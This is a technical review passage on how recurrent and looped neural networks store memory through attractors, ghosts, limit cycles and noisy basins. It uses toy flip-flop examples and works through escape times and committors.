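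A state that leaves could also have started at a saddle. Koch and Nandan (2026), in *Generalized Saddle-Node Ghosts and Their Composite Structures in Dynamical Systems*, separate the two by following the eigenvalues along the trajectory. Their algorithm, GhostID, has three steps:

1. Find the points on a simulated trajectory where the speed is lowest locally.
2. Check that the trajectory leaves a small neighbourhood of each one.
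3. Check whether any eigenvalue of the Jacobian rises from negative to positive along that stretch.

In the normal form, the eigenvalue 2κ changes sign in this way, whereas eigenvalues close to a saddle keep their signs. In a model of a coral reef, the algorithm correctly rejected a slow stretch beside a saddle and flagged a later one as a ghost. It also rejected slow stretches in a model neuron whose two variables change at very different rates. The algorithm's third step relies on a conjecture that Koch and Nandan tested on many systems but did not prove. Noise can make the algorithm fail by pushing a trajectory back and forth through the bottleneck.

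Varying a parameter, such as a small constant input, also helps distinguish a ghost from a fixed point. A fixed point whose eigenvalues are all well away from zero shifts only slightly. A ghost's holding time T scales as 1/√r, so quadrupling r halves it. If r changes in proportion to the parameter, a plot of 1/T² against the parameter is a straight line that reaches zero where the stable point and the saddle appear. Koch and Nandan's software can track a ghost as the parameter changes, and in a climate model described below, every ghost traced back to a saddle-node bifurcation.

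### Is the stored value real?

A ghost has no basin in the sense used so far, because every trajectory that enters it ends somewhere else. The basin label of a state near the ghost is already determined by that destination. Yet the state may stay near the ghost for the whole task, and it is unclear whether the value it seems to hold is a variable at all.

Changing the state within a basin can change the output during a trial, which counts against the view that only the basin label is real. Suppose the output is 0 while κ is below 1 and switches to 1 afterwards, and a trial lasts 50 time units. If the state is left at κ = 0, the output stays at 0 throughout the trial. If an experimenter sets κ to 0.5, the output switches after about one time unit. Both states have the same basin label, so a model containing only that label cannot predict the effect of the intervention within the trial.

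The alternative is to treat the value as real over a stated time horizon. Sussillo and Barak defend slow points similarly, arguing that few realistic tasks need infinite memory and that noise can make a very slow point indistinguishable from a fixed one. A true stable point may also be barely more robust than a slow one. With r = −0.0001, the unstable point is only 0.02 from the stable one, so a forward push of 0.05 dislodges the memory there too.

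But states near the ghost are not all equivalent over a given horizon. A state at −0.05 has 294 time units left before it escapes, and one at +0.05 has 20. They need different labels for a 50-unit trial, although they are close together and have the same destination. Pushing a state from 0 back to −0.05 also increases its remaining time from 157 units to 294. The value held at a ghost is thus partly a measure of time. It can serve as a causal variable if the model states how long the value must last and groups states by whether they will last that long. A later section builds such a label. The same model would give wrong predictions for a 500-unit trial, and the 50-unit data would not reveal this.

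### Ghosts during training

Dinc and colleagues used this sensitivity to timing to explain why memory tasks are hard to learn. They trained the normal form, adjusting only r, to keep its output at 0 until time T and at 1 from T to 2T. A state starting at κ = 0 escapes after π/(2√r), so the correct value is r\* = π²/(4T²).

If r drops below r\*/4, the state has not left the slow region when the trial ends. The output is 0 throughout and small changes in r don't affect it, so the gradient is zero. Dinc and colleagues call this range the no-learning zone. It includes real stable points, where r is negative, and ghosts that last longer than the trial.

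Training can fall into the zone by overshooting. The slope of the loss close to r\* is 2T³/π² on either side, so gradient descent jumps back and forth across the minimum. A downward step of ¾r\* ends the training. Setting the learning rate α times the slope equal to that step gives the critical rate:

α\* · 2T³/π² = 3π²/(16T²), so α\* = 3π⁴/(32T⁵)

For T = 100, α\* is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, and learning failed in simulations with higher learning rates. If the loss is averaged over the trial instead of summed, α\* is proportional to T⁻⁴, so doubling the delay divides the maximum usable learning rate by 16. The formula assumes that the output switches instantly.

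A rank-one network of 100 units behaved much as the equation predicts. At a low learning rate, its loss dropped abruptly when a ghost formed. At a higher rate, a saddle-node bifurcation created a stable point that trapped the state, and the gradient almost vanished. In the successful run, the network had exactly one fixed point after every epoch, so its ghost was a "remnant" in the sense that a small change in the weights would create a stable point there, not in the sense that the network once had one.

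Rank-two networks combined ghosts with attractors. In one task, the network received one of two cues and, after a 50-millisecond delay, had to indicate which one. Training first produced two attractors, one for each response, but the network responded too early. Further training produced two ghosts, one for each cue, which delayed the response. If each trajectory goes on to the attractor for its response, the basin label identifies the cue throughout the delay, and the ghost controls only when the response appears. A causal model without the ghosts would then predict the correct responses but get their timing wrong.

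Ghosts also appeared in full-rank networks, though Dinc and colleagues examined the dynamics of only one such network per task. The network trained on the two-cue task used a ghost to delay its response to one cue and a curved path through state space for the other. A second network, trained to judge whether two successive cues matched, used a ghost together with several fixed points.

The researchers tested two remedies. The first was to let training adjust more ranks of the weight matrix. The critical learning rate was almost two orders of magnitude higher in full-rank networks than in rank-one networks, but some full-rank networks still got stuck. The second was to make the output less confident by making its switch from 0 to 1 less steep, so that the gradient does not vanish completely. Of 100 rank-one networks trained at a high learning rate, 74 learned the task at some point, but 48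 were in the no-learning zone at the end, so at least 22 had learned it and then lost it. After the researchers lowered the output confidence of those 48, their average accuracy recovered. The same change helped full-rank networks on the two-cue task, and some reached perfect accuracy, but very low confidence stopped them from sustaining what they learned.

Engineers have also tried to design networks with ghost attractors. In *Ghost Attractor Networks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a network for choosing robot actions in which each mode of behaviour has its own basin. A change of context is meant to turn the current basin into a ghost, so that the state escapes to another basin. As evidence that a trained network works this way, they report that the slope of its learned potential shrank by 67% over five integration steps. The slope would also shrink this way if the state were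 settling into an ordinary basin, so the measurement doesn't establish that the network switches through ghosts.

### Channels and cycles

A ghost has no basin in the usual sense, but *Ghost channels and ghost cycles guiding long transients in dynamical systems* (Koch, Nandan and colleagues, 2024) defines a finite-time counterpart. A ghost attracting set is a bounded region that every trajectory eventually leaves, and its ghost basin is a set of states that all reach the region in finite time. Unlike ordinary basins, ghost basins can overlap, because a trajectory may visit one ghost and then another.

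If every trajectory leaving one ghost enters the ghost basin of the next, the ghosts form a ghost channel. If the last also leads back to the first, they form a ghost cycle. Chains of saddles can produce similar sequences of long pauses, but they are more sensitive to noise. When Koch and colleagues added noise, the time spent at a saddle fell steadily as the noise grew, while the time spent at a ghost stayed about the same over two orders of magnitude of noise. Trajectories also stayed closer together in a ghost channel than in a chain of saddles.

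Two coupled toy flip-flops are enough to make a channel. Koch and Nandan studied a climate model in which each of two elements, such as an ice sheet, follows the toy flip-flop's equation, with an input that depends on global temperature. The elements reinforce each other and respond at different speeds. With warming just above both thresholds, the model had three ghosts, and one trajectory paused at two of them before it settled. Slowing the faster element broke this channel and eventually created another, which led from the same first ghost to the third. Changing only the speeds does not move the fixed points, so a list of them would not have shown that the path had changed.

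Koch and Nandan also extend the definition of a ghost. They give each ghost a type j,k, where j is the number of directions in which fixed points merged and k is the number of directions that repel. The ghosts that Dinc and colleagues define have type 1,0. A ghost of type 2,0 still gathers trajectories but can send them out in more than one direction. A ghost with k above zero repels most trajectories. In a model of two identical coupled neurons, a stable point, a repelling point and two saddles merged and left a ghost of type 2,0.

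Larger systems can contain networks of ghosts. In a simulated network of 12 genes, each close to a saddle-node bifurcation, Koch and Nandan found more ghosts than genes. Of the three runs they show from random starting states, two ended up circling endlessly through the same three ghosts, and the third passed through two others before reaching a stable state. For these runs, the basin label distinguishes the cycle from the stable state but does not identify which of the cycle's three ghosts the network is at.

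## Trajectories that settle late or never

A basin label identifies the attractor where a state would eventually come to rest, but most tasks require the network to respond before then. The state may also never settle, either because it ends up on a cycle or because new input arrives too often.

A basin label can still identify the stored item when a trajectory settles late. The toy flip-flop settles slowly from a state close to zero, but states on either side of zero have different labels from the start. The label no longer identifies the item when states that hold different items lie in the same basin.

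### Four ways to remember a digit

*Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (Ghazizadeh and Ching, 2021) reports many networks of this kind. Each network had 1,000 units and received two noisy signals derived from handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, with a delay after each signal. It then had to output the sum of the two digits. Training penalised errors only during the delays and the response. During the delays, a linear readout had to hold a constant value for the digit, but the units' activity could keep changing as long as the changes cancelled out in the readout.

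To see what held the digit, they stopped trials at the end of the first delay and let the networks run on without input for ten times the length of a trial. The 1,524 trained networks used four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Networks | What the state does if the delay continues |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fixed point | 703 (46%) | Stays at a stable point that represents the digit |
| Indirect fixed point | 534 (35%) | Drifts to the same stable point for either digit |
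| Limit cycle | 182 (12%) | Drifts to a cycle |
| Mixed | 105 (7%) | Drifts to a stable point or a cycle, depending on the stimulus |

The basin label clearly encodes the digit only in the direct networks. In an indirect network, all trials lead to the same stable point, so the label never varies. The state's position on a slow surface that leads to that point encodes the digit instead. Such a network still has more than one basin, because its equation is symmetric and every stable point has a mirror image with all the signs reversed. In a mixed network, the label can take two values, but which one it takes may depend on the noise in a particular signal as well as on the digit.

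When Ghazizadeh and Ching lengthened the delay, even to five times its normal length, the direct networks were unaffected. The indirect networks kept the digit until the delay had roughly doubled, then gradually lost it. The limit-cycle and mixed networks also lost it.

Noise in the first signal had the opposite effect. Modest noise made the direct networks answer incorrectly, because it built up while the signal was on and carried the state into the wrong basin. The indirect and limit-cycle networks tolerated noise with more than ten times the variance of the signal, and the mixed networks also withstood large disturbances. Ghazizadeh and Ching suggest that these networks have no competing attractors to capture a displaced state.

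The noise stopped when the signal did, so this experiment tests how a digit gets into memory, not how well the memory lasts. In the direct networks, the label kept its value through the delay, as it should, but the value was wrong. The rule for updating the label failed because two noisy versions of the same digit could send the state to different basins.

The percentages in the table also depend on the training settings. Networks that started with strong random feedback tended to become direct, while those that started with weak feedback became only indirect or limit-cycle networks. The indirect mechanism appeared only when training ignored errors outside the delays and the response.

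### Memory on the way to a cycle

A cycle is an attractor, so states that converge to it have a basin label. This label would identify the item if each item had its own cycle. In the networks in Ichikawa and Kaneko's *Short-term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2021), all trajectories lead to the same cycle, so the label is the same for every item.

Those networks had 256 units and compared the frequencies of two noisy sine waves separated by a delay. They were over 95% accurate when the frequencies, which ranged from 1 to 5, differed by more than 1. The activity oscillated during the delay, and by the end its amplitude was larger when the first frequency was lower. Waves of the same frequency but different phases ended at different points of the same oscillation, so the network had discarded the phase, which the task did not need. When Ichikawa and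 Kaneko left out the second wave, the amplitude slowly grew until every trajectory was on one limit cycle and the first frequency was lost.

A toy version uses the flip-flop's equation, slowed down a hundredfold, for the radius of a rotating state:

dr/dt = 0.01(r − r³), dθ/dt = 1

Every starting state except the origin converges to the circle r = 1, so starting amplitudes of 0.3 and 0.6 have the same basin label. After 30 time units they have grown to 0.39 and 0.71, and a readout can still distinguish them. After 500 units they differ by about 0.0002.

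Training slowed the forgetting but did not prevent it. As accuracy rose, the networks took longer to reach the cycle, eventually about twelve times as long as the first wave and the delay combined. Training with noise made the memory more robust by collapsing disturbances onto a few directions, not by returning disturbed states to their original paths faster. Ichikawa and Kaneko argue that a shift along the path is harmless because it leaves the amplitude unchanged.

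They contrast their task, which requires a continuous memory, with tasks that use a few fixed frequencies. For such tasks, they cite earlier work in which networks formed several fixed points. But a discrete task does not guarantee a stable point for each item. Ghazizadeh and Ching's networks had to remember only a 0 or a 1, and more than half did so without a stable point for each value.

A cycle can also store information in its phase. In the toy system, two states that are a quarter-turn apart stay a quarter-turn apart forever, even though they have the same basin label. Noise would gradually erase this memory. As Khona and Fiete explain, a limit cycle corrects displacements away from itself but not along itself, so the typical timing error grows with the square root of elapsed time.

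### What decides between slow points and cycles

Whether a network forms a limit cycle can depend on details that have little to do with memory, such as the learning rate. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) began with a task in which the network starts in a given state, keeps its output at 0 during a delay and then switches it to 1. Rank-two networks of 100 units trained at low learning rates solved the task by forming a slow-point manifold, a line or surface of points where the state moves slowly, which delayed the switch until the response was due. Those trained at higher rates solved it by forming limit cycles.

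Both solutions gave the same output during the trial. Afterwards, the networks with slow points settled at a stable point, while the networks with a cycle went round it again and repeated the response. One network switched solutions during training, as its line of slow points bent into a curve and then became a cycle.

A one-parameter model explains why longer delays favour cycles. Let x = sin(2πrt), with an output of 1 when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The output switches to 1 after half a period, 1/(2r), so the correct r for a delay T is 1/(2T). If r falls below 1/[2(T + R)], where R is the length of the response period, the output stays at 0 for the whole trial and the gradient vanishes, as it does in the no-learning zone for ghosts. The highest learning rate that avoids this falls as T⁻² to T⁻³, compared with T⁻⁴ to T⁻⁵ for the slow-point model. Doubling the delay therefore divides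 the maximum rate by 4 to 8 for a cycle but by 16 to 32 for slow points.

Kurtkaya and colleagues then trained more than 35,000 networks, without restricting their rank, to remember which of two cues they had received. Longer delays and higher learning rates again favoured limit cycles, and slow-point manifolds appeared at short delays and low rates. When the task also required the output to return to zero after the response, slow-point manifolds no longer appeared, and the networks that learned the task used limit cycles. The maximum learnable delay followed a power law in the learning rate, with fitted exponents of about 2.4 for the original task and 1.6 for the modified one.

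The extra requirement changed only what happened after the response, not what the network had to remember or for how long. This is a problem for anyone who finds basins by running a network past the end of its trials, because training may never have constrained what the network does there. Knowing that a network uses a cycle also doesn't establish whether the basin label identifies the cue. It does if the two cues lead to different cycles, but if they lead to the same one, the cue must be encoded in the phase or in the path towards the cycle.

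### Basins of equal settling time

The word "basin" has a different meaning in recent work on looped reasoning models. These models apply the same layers repeatedly to an internal (latent) state and decode an answer from it. The puzzle stays fixed while the model loops, so each puzzle defines its own dynamical system, in which the solution should be a stable fixed point.

Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, studied such models on hard Sudoku puzzles, mazes, visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark and Countdown, an arithmetic game. They used a different model for each task. The starting latent state is arbitrary, so they could vary it while keeping the puzzle the same:

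1. Choose a random two-dimensional slice through the space of starting states.
2. Run the model from each point on a 200 × 200 grid in the slice.
3. Count the loops until the decoded answer stops changing.
4. Colour each point by that number.

The coloured regions are their "basins". Colour shows how long a point takes to settle, regardless of its route, and points with different colours usually reach the same solution. So far, this report has grouped states into basins by destination, and by that definition nearly the whole slice is one basin.

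Lai and colleagues measured how intricate the pattern is by dividing each slice into small boxes, calculating the Shannon entropy of the settling times in each box, and averaging the results. A box's entropy is zero if every start takes six loops, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if half take six and half take nine. This "basin entropy" rose strongly with the average number of loops a puzzle needed. On hard puzzles the borders between regions were fractal, although in some models the fractal structure faded at finer scales.

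The data selection partly explains the single destination. It excluded slices in which fewer than 90% of the starts reached the model's final solution, and slices in which more than 1% ran out of loops. The correlation therefore leaves out cases where a model settles on several different answers, which are the cases where an ordinary basin label would be informative.

Settling time has an exact update rule, in which each loop reduces the remaining time by one until the answer is final. But this rule follows from the definition, as the basin label's persistence does, and it doesn't identify the intermediate answers, which are found in the transient. Fast trajectories went almost directly to the solution, while slow ones lingered at states that decoded to nearly correct answers, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a path into a dead end.

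Lai and colleagues attribute these delays to saddles. Two states that start close together can pass on opposite sides of a saddle, take very different routes and meet again at the solution. This is transient chaos, in which small differences grow for a while but cannot last because the trajectories end at the same point. To locate it, the researchers recorded the maximum distance between each trajectory's decoded answer and those of its neighbours. The model also switched between candidate answers more often on puzzles with larger separations.

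A ghost could also separate two neighbours in this way if one left it many loops before the other, so the separation is not conclusive evidence of a saddle. The experiment intervened on the starting state, which establishes that this state affects how long the model takes. It did not place the model at a chosen wrong answer to see what it would do next, so whether "the wrong answer it is near" is a useful causal variable remains open.

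### Wrong answers that lose their stability

A smaller model gives more direct evidence of saddles. Lai and colleagues trained a looped transformer to solve eight linear equations in eight unknowns using arithmetic modulo 3, so each problem has 3⁸ = 6,561 candidate solutions. Early in training, the model had many stable fixed points, most of which were wrong answers. Each trajectory went smoothly to a nearby fixed point, and the map of settling times was not fractal.

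After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong answers lost stability and became saddles, and trajectories began to reach the correct solution. Accuracy, basin entropy and the number of unstable directions along the trajectories all rose sharply. Small disturbances grew only in the unknowns that required several steps of elimination, and died out in those the model could find by direct substitution.

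Before this change, the basin label identified the answer the model would give. Afterwards, every start led to the correct answer, so the label was constant. But the route and settling time still depended on which of the old basins the start was in, because the saddles still attracted the states that once ended there.

### Fixed points in looped language models

Looped language models use the same design to predict text. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four of them on 256 maths word problems and compared the latent state after each loop with the state after 128 loops. Huginn-0125, Parcae and a Llama model converted to use loops quickly approached a fixed point, but Ouro kept drifting.

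Blayney and colleagues use "cyclic" to describe converged behaviour in which each layer's output approaches its own fixed point. Each loop passes through several layers, so the state changes from layer to layer but is the same each time it returns to a given layer. This is not a limit cycle. Departures from fixed points, including orbits that continue from loop to loop, affected at most 0.14% of tokens in Huginn, and only 0.02% without a system prompt. These figures depend on thresholds that the researchers set by eye.

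Unlike Ouro, the three models that converge use input injection, which feeds the prompt back in at every loop. In tests on untrained models, no design was stable without it, and most were stable with it.

Input injection also changes what a basin label could mean. Without it, the update is the same for every prompt of a given length, and the prompt affects only the starting state. If such a model settled, it could give two prompts different answers only by settling into different stable states, as a flip-flop does. With injection, each prompt defines its own update, so the model can give different answers even if each prompt has only one attractor. The basin label can then be constant for each prompt, as it nearly is for the puzzles in Lai and colleagues' analysis. Convergence alone doesn't show how many attractors a prompt has.

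A network can also settle into a state that gives a wrong answer. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, trained small looped transformers on four-digit addition. The position of the normalisation step, which rescales the activity, determined how they failed. In some designs the state grew until accuracy collapsed, while in others it stayed bounded but settled at fixed points that gave poor answers.

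As a remedy, Yang and colleagues vary the number of loops during training and penalise the Jacobian's spectral radius, the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues. This pushes the model towards stable fixed points while still rewarding correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, Ouro's accuracy fell by 20.47% from its peak after eight loops. With the new training it fell by 8.26%, from a peak that was 4.01% higher. Blayney and colleagues found a similar benefit in small Parcae models by adjusting the share of the state carried over from one loop to the next. With a share of 0.25, predictions held up beyond the 16 loops used in training, but with a share of 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse.

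### The case against attractors

A looped model's prompt stays fixed while it runs, but an animal's surroundings do not. Koch, Nandan and colleagues (2024), in *Biological computations*, argue that attractors therefore explain very little of how living systems process information. Their argument has five steps:

1. Living systems must respond in real time to signals that change and break off. A fox has to keep running when a rabbit disappears behind a bush, and turn when it comes out somewhere else.
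2. Attractor-based accounts identify each result of a computation with a stable state, and inputs move the system between these states.
3. A stable state outlasts the signal that caused it. This preserves the memory but leaves the system unresponsive to later signals.
4. Changing signals also move, create and destroy the stable states, so a list of them does not describe the path that the system takes.
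5. Since living systems both remember and stay responsive, a theory of their computations should be based on transients.

Their main example is the epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR), a protein that cells use to detect a growth factor and move towards it. In a bistable model of the receptor network, a pulse of growth factor switches the network from a low-activity state to a high-activity one, where it stays after the pulse ends, so further pulses have no effect. In simulations, a cell with this network keeps moving in the direction of the first signal unless a later one is about seven times as strong.

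Koch and colleagues report that the receptor network in epithelial cells sits at the edge of bistability, where only the low-activity state is stable and a ghost remains in place of the high one. After a pulse, activity stays high for about 40 minutes on average and then returns to the low state. A new pulse during that time prolongs the high activity, and a later one starts a new episode.

The toy flip-flop can do the same. A constant background input of −0.39 removes the positive attractor and leaves only a ghost, which delays the return of a state that a pulse has pushed to +1. Another positive pulse restarts the delay. The state always settles at the same attractor in the end, so the resting label is constant and the memory lies in the time left before the state falls back.

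However, the third step is too general. The bistable receptor gets stuck because growth factor pushes it in only one direction. A flip-flop that receives pulses of both signs stays responsive. So does the turnstile that Koch and colleagues use to illustrate attractor-based computation, because a coin opens it and a push closes it. Discrete attractors make a system insensitive to repeats of the same signal, which matters for a cell that has no separate signal to reset it.

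The fourth step is right about the attractors under the current input, but it doesn't rule out a label defined at rest. Under frequent kicks of ±1.5, the toy flip-flop never settles, yet its resting label always matches the sign of the latest kick. Whether such a label works depends on whether the system has several attractors at rest and whether its inputs move states between their basins consistently.

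### Chains of saddles

Transients must be repeatable to carry information. One proposed mechanism is the heteroclinic channel, a series of saddles in which the path leaving each saddle leads to the next. The state slows down near each saddle and moves quickly between them. Researchers have proposed such channels to explain sequences of neural activity, such as those that occur when an animal senses an odour. The basin label stays the same along a channel that leads to one attractor, but the saddle that the state is near changes.

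Noise shortens these pauses by keeping the state from getting very close to a saddle's stable manifold. It can also push the state across the manifold, so that the state leaves the saddle in the opposite direction and misses the next one.

Koch and colleagues conclude that heteroclinic channels are unlikely to be a general basis for computation in noisy living systems, and favour ghosts instead. They also consider chaotic itinerancy, in which a state wanders between the remains of former attractors, but this requires chaotic dynamics.

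### The reply from attractor networks

Khona and Fiete had already argued two years earlier that attractor networks can work while receiving input, and that this input is often an essential part of the computation. The head-direction system, an animal's internal compass, has a ring of stable states, one for each direction. Signals about turning speed move the state around the ring, and landmarks can reset it. The population's activity still stays on the same ring, both when the animal is awake and during REM sleep. Similarly, a circuit that controls eye position adds up brief movement commands and holds the total after each one ends.

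Decision networks can first accumulate evidence along a continuous set of states, where new evidence can still reverse the movement, and then fall into one of two discrete attractors. Khona and Fiete note that if competition between the options is too strong, the network commits early and discounts later evidence. Koch and colleagues describe the same loss of responsiveness, but here it depends on how the network is tuned.

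Khona and Fiete recommend testing for attractors with steady inputs that do not favour any of the proposed states, since input could otherwise create the pattern by itself. Koch and colleagues, by contrast, focus mainly on inputs that keep changing. Evidence that a circuit has attractors under steady inputs does not establish that they explain its responses to changing ones, although the head-direction system suggests that they sometimes do.

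This defence supports basin labels less than it supports attractors in general. Khona and Fiete consider the evidence for continuous attractors in the brain stronger than the evidence for circuits with many discrete ones. In a head-direction ring, the position on the ring represents the direction the animal faces, but all the states around the ring belong to one attractor with one basin, so the basin label is the same for every direction.

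## Basins in finite time and under noise

Experiments last a finite time, and brains and some trained networks are noisy. To measure basin labels, researchers therefore have to specify how long the network runs and how close its state must get to an attractor to count as settled.

### A label with a deadline

Draw a region around each attractor and call it that attractor's core. Then choose a deadline T and a read-out time R, no earlier than T. The finite-horizon label is

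B_T(x) = i, if the trajectory from x enters core i by time T and stays there until R

and all other states are undecided.

For the toy flip-flop, let the cores be x ≤ −0.9 and x ≥ 0.9. Without noise or input, a state that enters a core never leaves, so R makes no difference. Since x²/(1 − x²) grows as e^(2t), the undecided states are those with

x²/(1 − x²) < (0.81/0.19) e^(−2T), or roughly |x| < 2.06 e^(−T)

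The undecided band has a half-width of 0.27 at T = 2, 0.10 at T = 3 and 0.014 at T = 5. The half-width also depends on where the cores start. The factor is 2.06 for cores starting at 0.9, 0.58 for cores starting at 0.5 and 7.0 for cores starting at 0.99. Shrinking the cores from 0.9 to 0.99 has the same effect as bringing the deadline forward by 1.22 time units. Changing the cores or the deadline can move states into or out of the undecided band, but it can't turn a −1 into a +1.

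This suggests a check for networks whose attractors are less certain. We can start from the states in which the inputs leave the network and compute their labels for T and 2T, using two core sizes. If a state's label changes from one attractor to another, one of the supposed attractors may be a ghost, or its core may extend across a boundary. If the undecided share stops shrinking, some trajectories are probably settling somewhere that has no core, such as a cycle. A claim like "this kick flips the memory" passes the check if each run behind it is decided and keeps the same label at every setting.

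With a deadline, the definition no longer guarantees that a state's label persists. With T = 5, a state at 0.01 is undecided, but one time unit later it is at 0.027 and has the label +1. A state at −0.01 is also undecided but ends up with the label −1. "Undecided" therefore can't serve as a third memory value with its own update rule. It is better to give such states no high-level value, which the partial maps of Geiger and colleagues allow.

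The core can be chosen to suit the inputs. A kick of +0.8 moves a state from −0.9 to −0.1, and the state takes 3.02 time units to return to −0.9. States further left return sooner. If the kicks are at least 3.02 time units apart, every state that started in the left core is back there before the next kick, so the label is preserved through a train of any length. The true minimum gap is 2.96, so this requirement is only slightly stricter than necessary. Cores that start at 0.5 would fail however long the gap, because the kick moves a state from −0.5 to +0.3, into the other basin.

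The same definition can label a value held at a ghost, but the label depends on the read-out time. The ghost with r = 0.0001 outputs 0 while κ is below 1, and this range can serve as its core. For a read-out at 50 time units, every state below κ = 0.018 counts as holding the value. At 200 time units, only states below κ = −0.005 do, and at 500 none do, because every state passes through the ghost within about 314 time units.

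### Basins that leak

To add noise of strength D to the toy system, write

dx = (x − x³)dt + √(2D) dW

where W is Brownian motion. Over a short time Δt, the noise adds a random displacement with variance 2DΔt. However weak it is, it will eventually push the state over the hump between the valleys. Asking where a trajectory ends up then has no answer, because it never stops switching.

Kramers' law gives the average time a state takes to get from one valley floor to the other. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews its proofs. In one dimension and for weak noise, the time is

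2π / √(V″(floor) · |V″(top)|) · e^(ΔV/D)

where V″ is the curvature of the potential and ΔV is the height of the hump above the floor. In the toy system, the curvatures are 2 and −1 and the height is ¼, so the mean escape time is about 4.44 e^(0.25/D).

| Noise D | Mean escape time | Chance of escape within 100 time units | Time until 1% have escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 84% | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 660 | 14% | 6.6 |
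| 0.025 | 98,000 | 0.1% | 980 |

The formula is an approximation. At D = 0.05, the exact integral gives about 730 instead of 660.

The last two columns assume that escape times follow an exponential distribution, which, as Berglund explains, becomes accurate as the noise gets weaker. The chance of losing the memory in the next moment then doesn't depend on how long the network has held it, so a high-level model only has to change its rule from "keep the value" to "keep the value with probability ½(1 + e^(−2t/E))", where t is the length of the silence and E is the mean escape time. The formula allows for states that escape and come back. For D = 0.05 and a silence of 100 time units, the probability is 87%.

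A basin can be used as a discrete variable if settling takes much less time than the task and escape takes much more. Most states of the toy system settle within three to five time units. At a noise intensity of D = 0.05, a task that tolerates 1% errors can last only 6.6 time units, which is not much longer than settling takes. Halving D extends the limit to 980 time units.

A small bias can make the two memories last for very different times. With a steady input of 0.1, well below the 0.385 that removes a valley, the hump is 0.16 above the left floor and 0.36 above the right one. At D = 0.05, the left memory lasts about 115 time units on average and the right one about 5,400, so a single figure for "the network's memory lifetime" would hide the difference.

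In a network with more units, escape also depends on the shape of the saddle between basins. If the dynamics run downhill on a potential, weak noise usually carries the state out near the lowest saddle, and escape is faster when that saddle is broader. The smallest instantaneous push out of the basin may cross the boundary somewhere else, so it doesn't show where noise will carry the state out.

Most trained networks don't follow the gradient of a potential. For these networks, large-deviation theory assigns each escape path an action, half the time integral of |dx/dt − f(x)|², where f is the noise-free velocity. The smallest action determines the exponential rate at which the escape time grows as the noise weakens. Berglund notes that this approach has not produced a rigorous value for the factor in front of the exponential.

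### The committor

Noise also blurs the boundary. Near it, the useful question is how likely a state is to reach one core before the other. That probability is the committor. For the toy system, let C(x) be the probability of reaching the right core first. The exact formula in Berglund's review gives

C(x) = ∫ from −0.9 to x of e^(V(y)/D) dy / ∫ from −0.9 to 0.9 of e^(V(y)/D) dy

Near zero, V(y) is about −y²/2, so the integrand is a bell curve with variance D. The committor is therefore approximately Φ(x/√D), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At D = 0.05, √D is 0.22, and states within 0.22 of zero have a 16% to 84% chance of ending up on the right. The exact integral gives 17% and 83%.

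The approximation gets worse further out. From x = 0.5, the exact chance of ending up on the left is 2.4%, almost twice the 1.3% that the normal curve gives.

The undecided band of the noise-free label shrinks towards zero width as the deadline gets later, but the zone blurred by noise does not. The two have equal widths at T ≈ 2.2 when D = 0.05. Waiting longer than that shows where a particular run went, but doesn't make the outcome more predictable from the starting state. Reducing the noise narrows the blurred zone only slowly, because its width scales as √D. Halving D multiplies the memory's lifetime by about 150 but narrows the zone by only 29%.

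With noise, kicks that would otherwise leave the memory unchanged can flip it. At D = 0.05, a single kick of +0.8 from rest at −1 has about a one in five chance of doing so.

Researchers rarely have a formula for the committor, but they can estimate it by starting many noisy runs from the same state and counting how many go to each basin. *Unravelling Metastable Markovian Open Quantum Systems* (2023) explains that, for classical systems, researchers can count at any time well after the runs settle and well before they escape, and the result depends only weakly on the choice of cores. When no such interval exists, the estimate depends on the time of the count.

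Near a saddle in a larger network, the committor can follow the same normal curve along a single weighted sum of the units' activities. *Local Koopman modes of saddle-point diffusions* (2026) shows that the weights must be a left eigenvector of the Jacobian, here the one for the unstable eigenvalue λ. The result is exact for a linear system whose two target regions begin at fixed values of that sum, but it can fail for regions of other shapes. The curve's width is √(D/λ), with D measured along the sum, so a weakly repelling saddle has a wider zone of uncertainty. The gradient of Dabholkar and Barak's function ψ at the saddle has the same weights, so a ψ learned without noise supplies the coordinate needed to predict noisy outcomes there.

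The surface where the committor equals ½ is a natural replacement for the separatrix and is sometimes called the stochastic separatrix (*An Introduction To Langer's Theory*, 2022). In the toy system, symmetry keeps this surface at zero. In general, it need not pass through the saddle, as *Geometric early warning indicator from stochastic separatrix structure* (2026) points out for a model ecosystem with two stable states.

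### False crossings and core sets

Labelling a noisy run by the sign of x gives far too many switches, because the state jitters back and forth across zero each time it crosses. At D = 0.05, a run sampled every 0.01 time units changes sign about 15 times for each real move from one core to the other. Sampling a hundred times as often raises this to about 150, so the apparent switching rate depends mostly on how often the run is sampled.

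Requiring the state to stay in a core doesn't work either. At the same noise level, a state that has settled in the right valley spends about a third of its time below 0.9, so the finite-horizon label would be "undecided" for many correctly recalled memories.

Chemists encountered this problem when they simplified molecular simulations into Markov state models, in which a molecule jumps between a few discrete states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. *Markov State Models for Rare Events in Molecular Dynamics* calls it the recrossing problem. If the discrete states fill the whole space and share borders, repeated crossings of those borders make transitions look too likely and slow processes look too fast.

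Buchete and Hummer (2007), in *Peptide Folding Kinetics from Replica Exchange Molecular Dynamics*, used a remedy that also applies directly to flip-flops. They studied a short peptide with five units, each either helical or not, so it had 2⁵ = 32 states, like a five-bit memory. They changed a unit's label only when its angles moved from a narrow region around one energy minimum to the region around the other, so excursions that turned back did not count. The relaxation times they calculated were then the same whether they counted transitions over 1 picosecond or 10.

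Schütte, Noé and colleagues (2011), in *Markov state models based on milestoning*, developed the theory behind this rule. The label b(t) is the index of the last core that the trajectory hit. They make two assumptions:

1. The system mixes within the neighbourhood of each core much faster than it moves between cores.
2. A trajectory outside all the cores soon hits one, so every long-lived state has a core.

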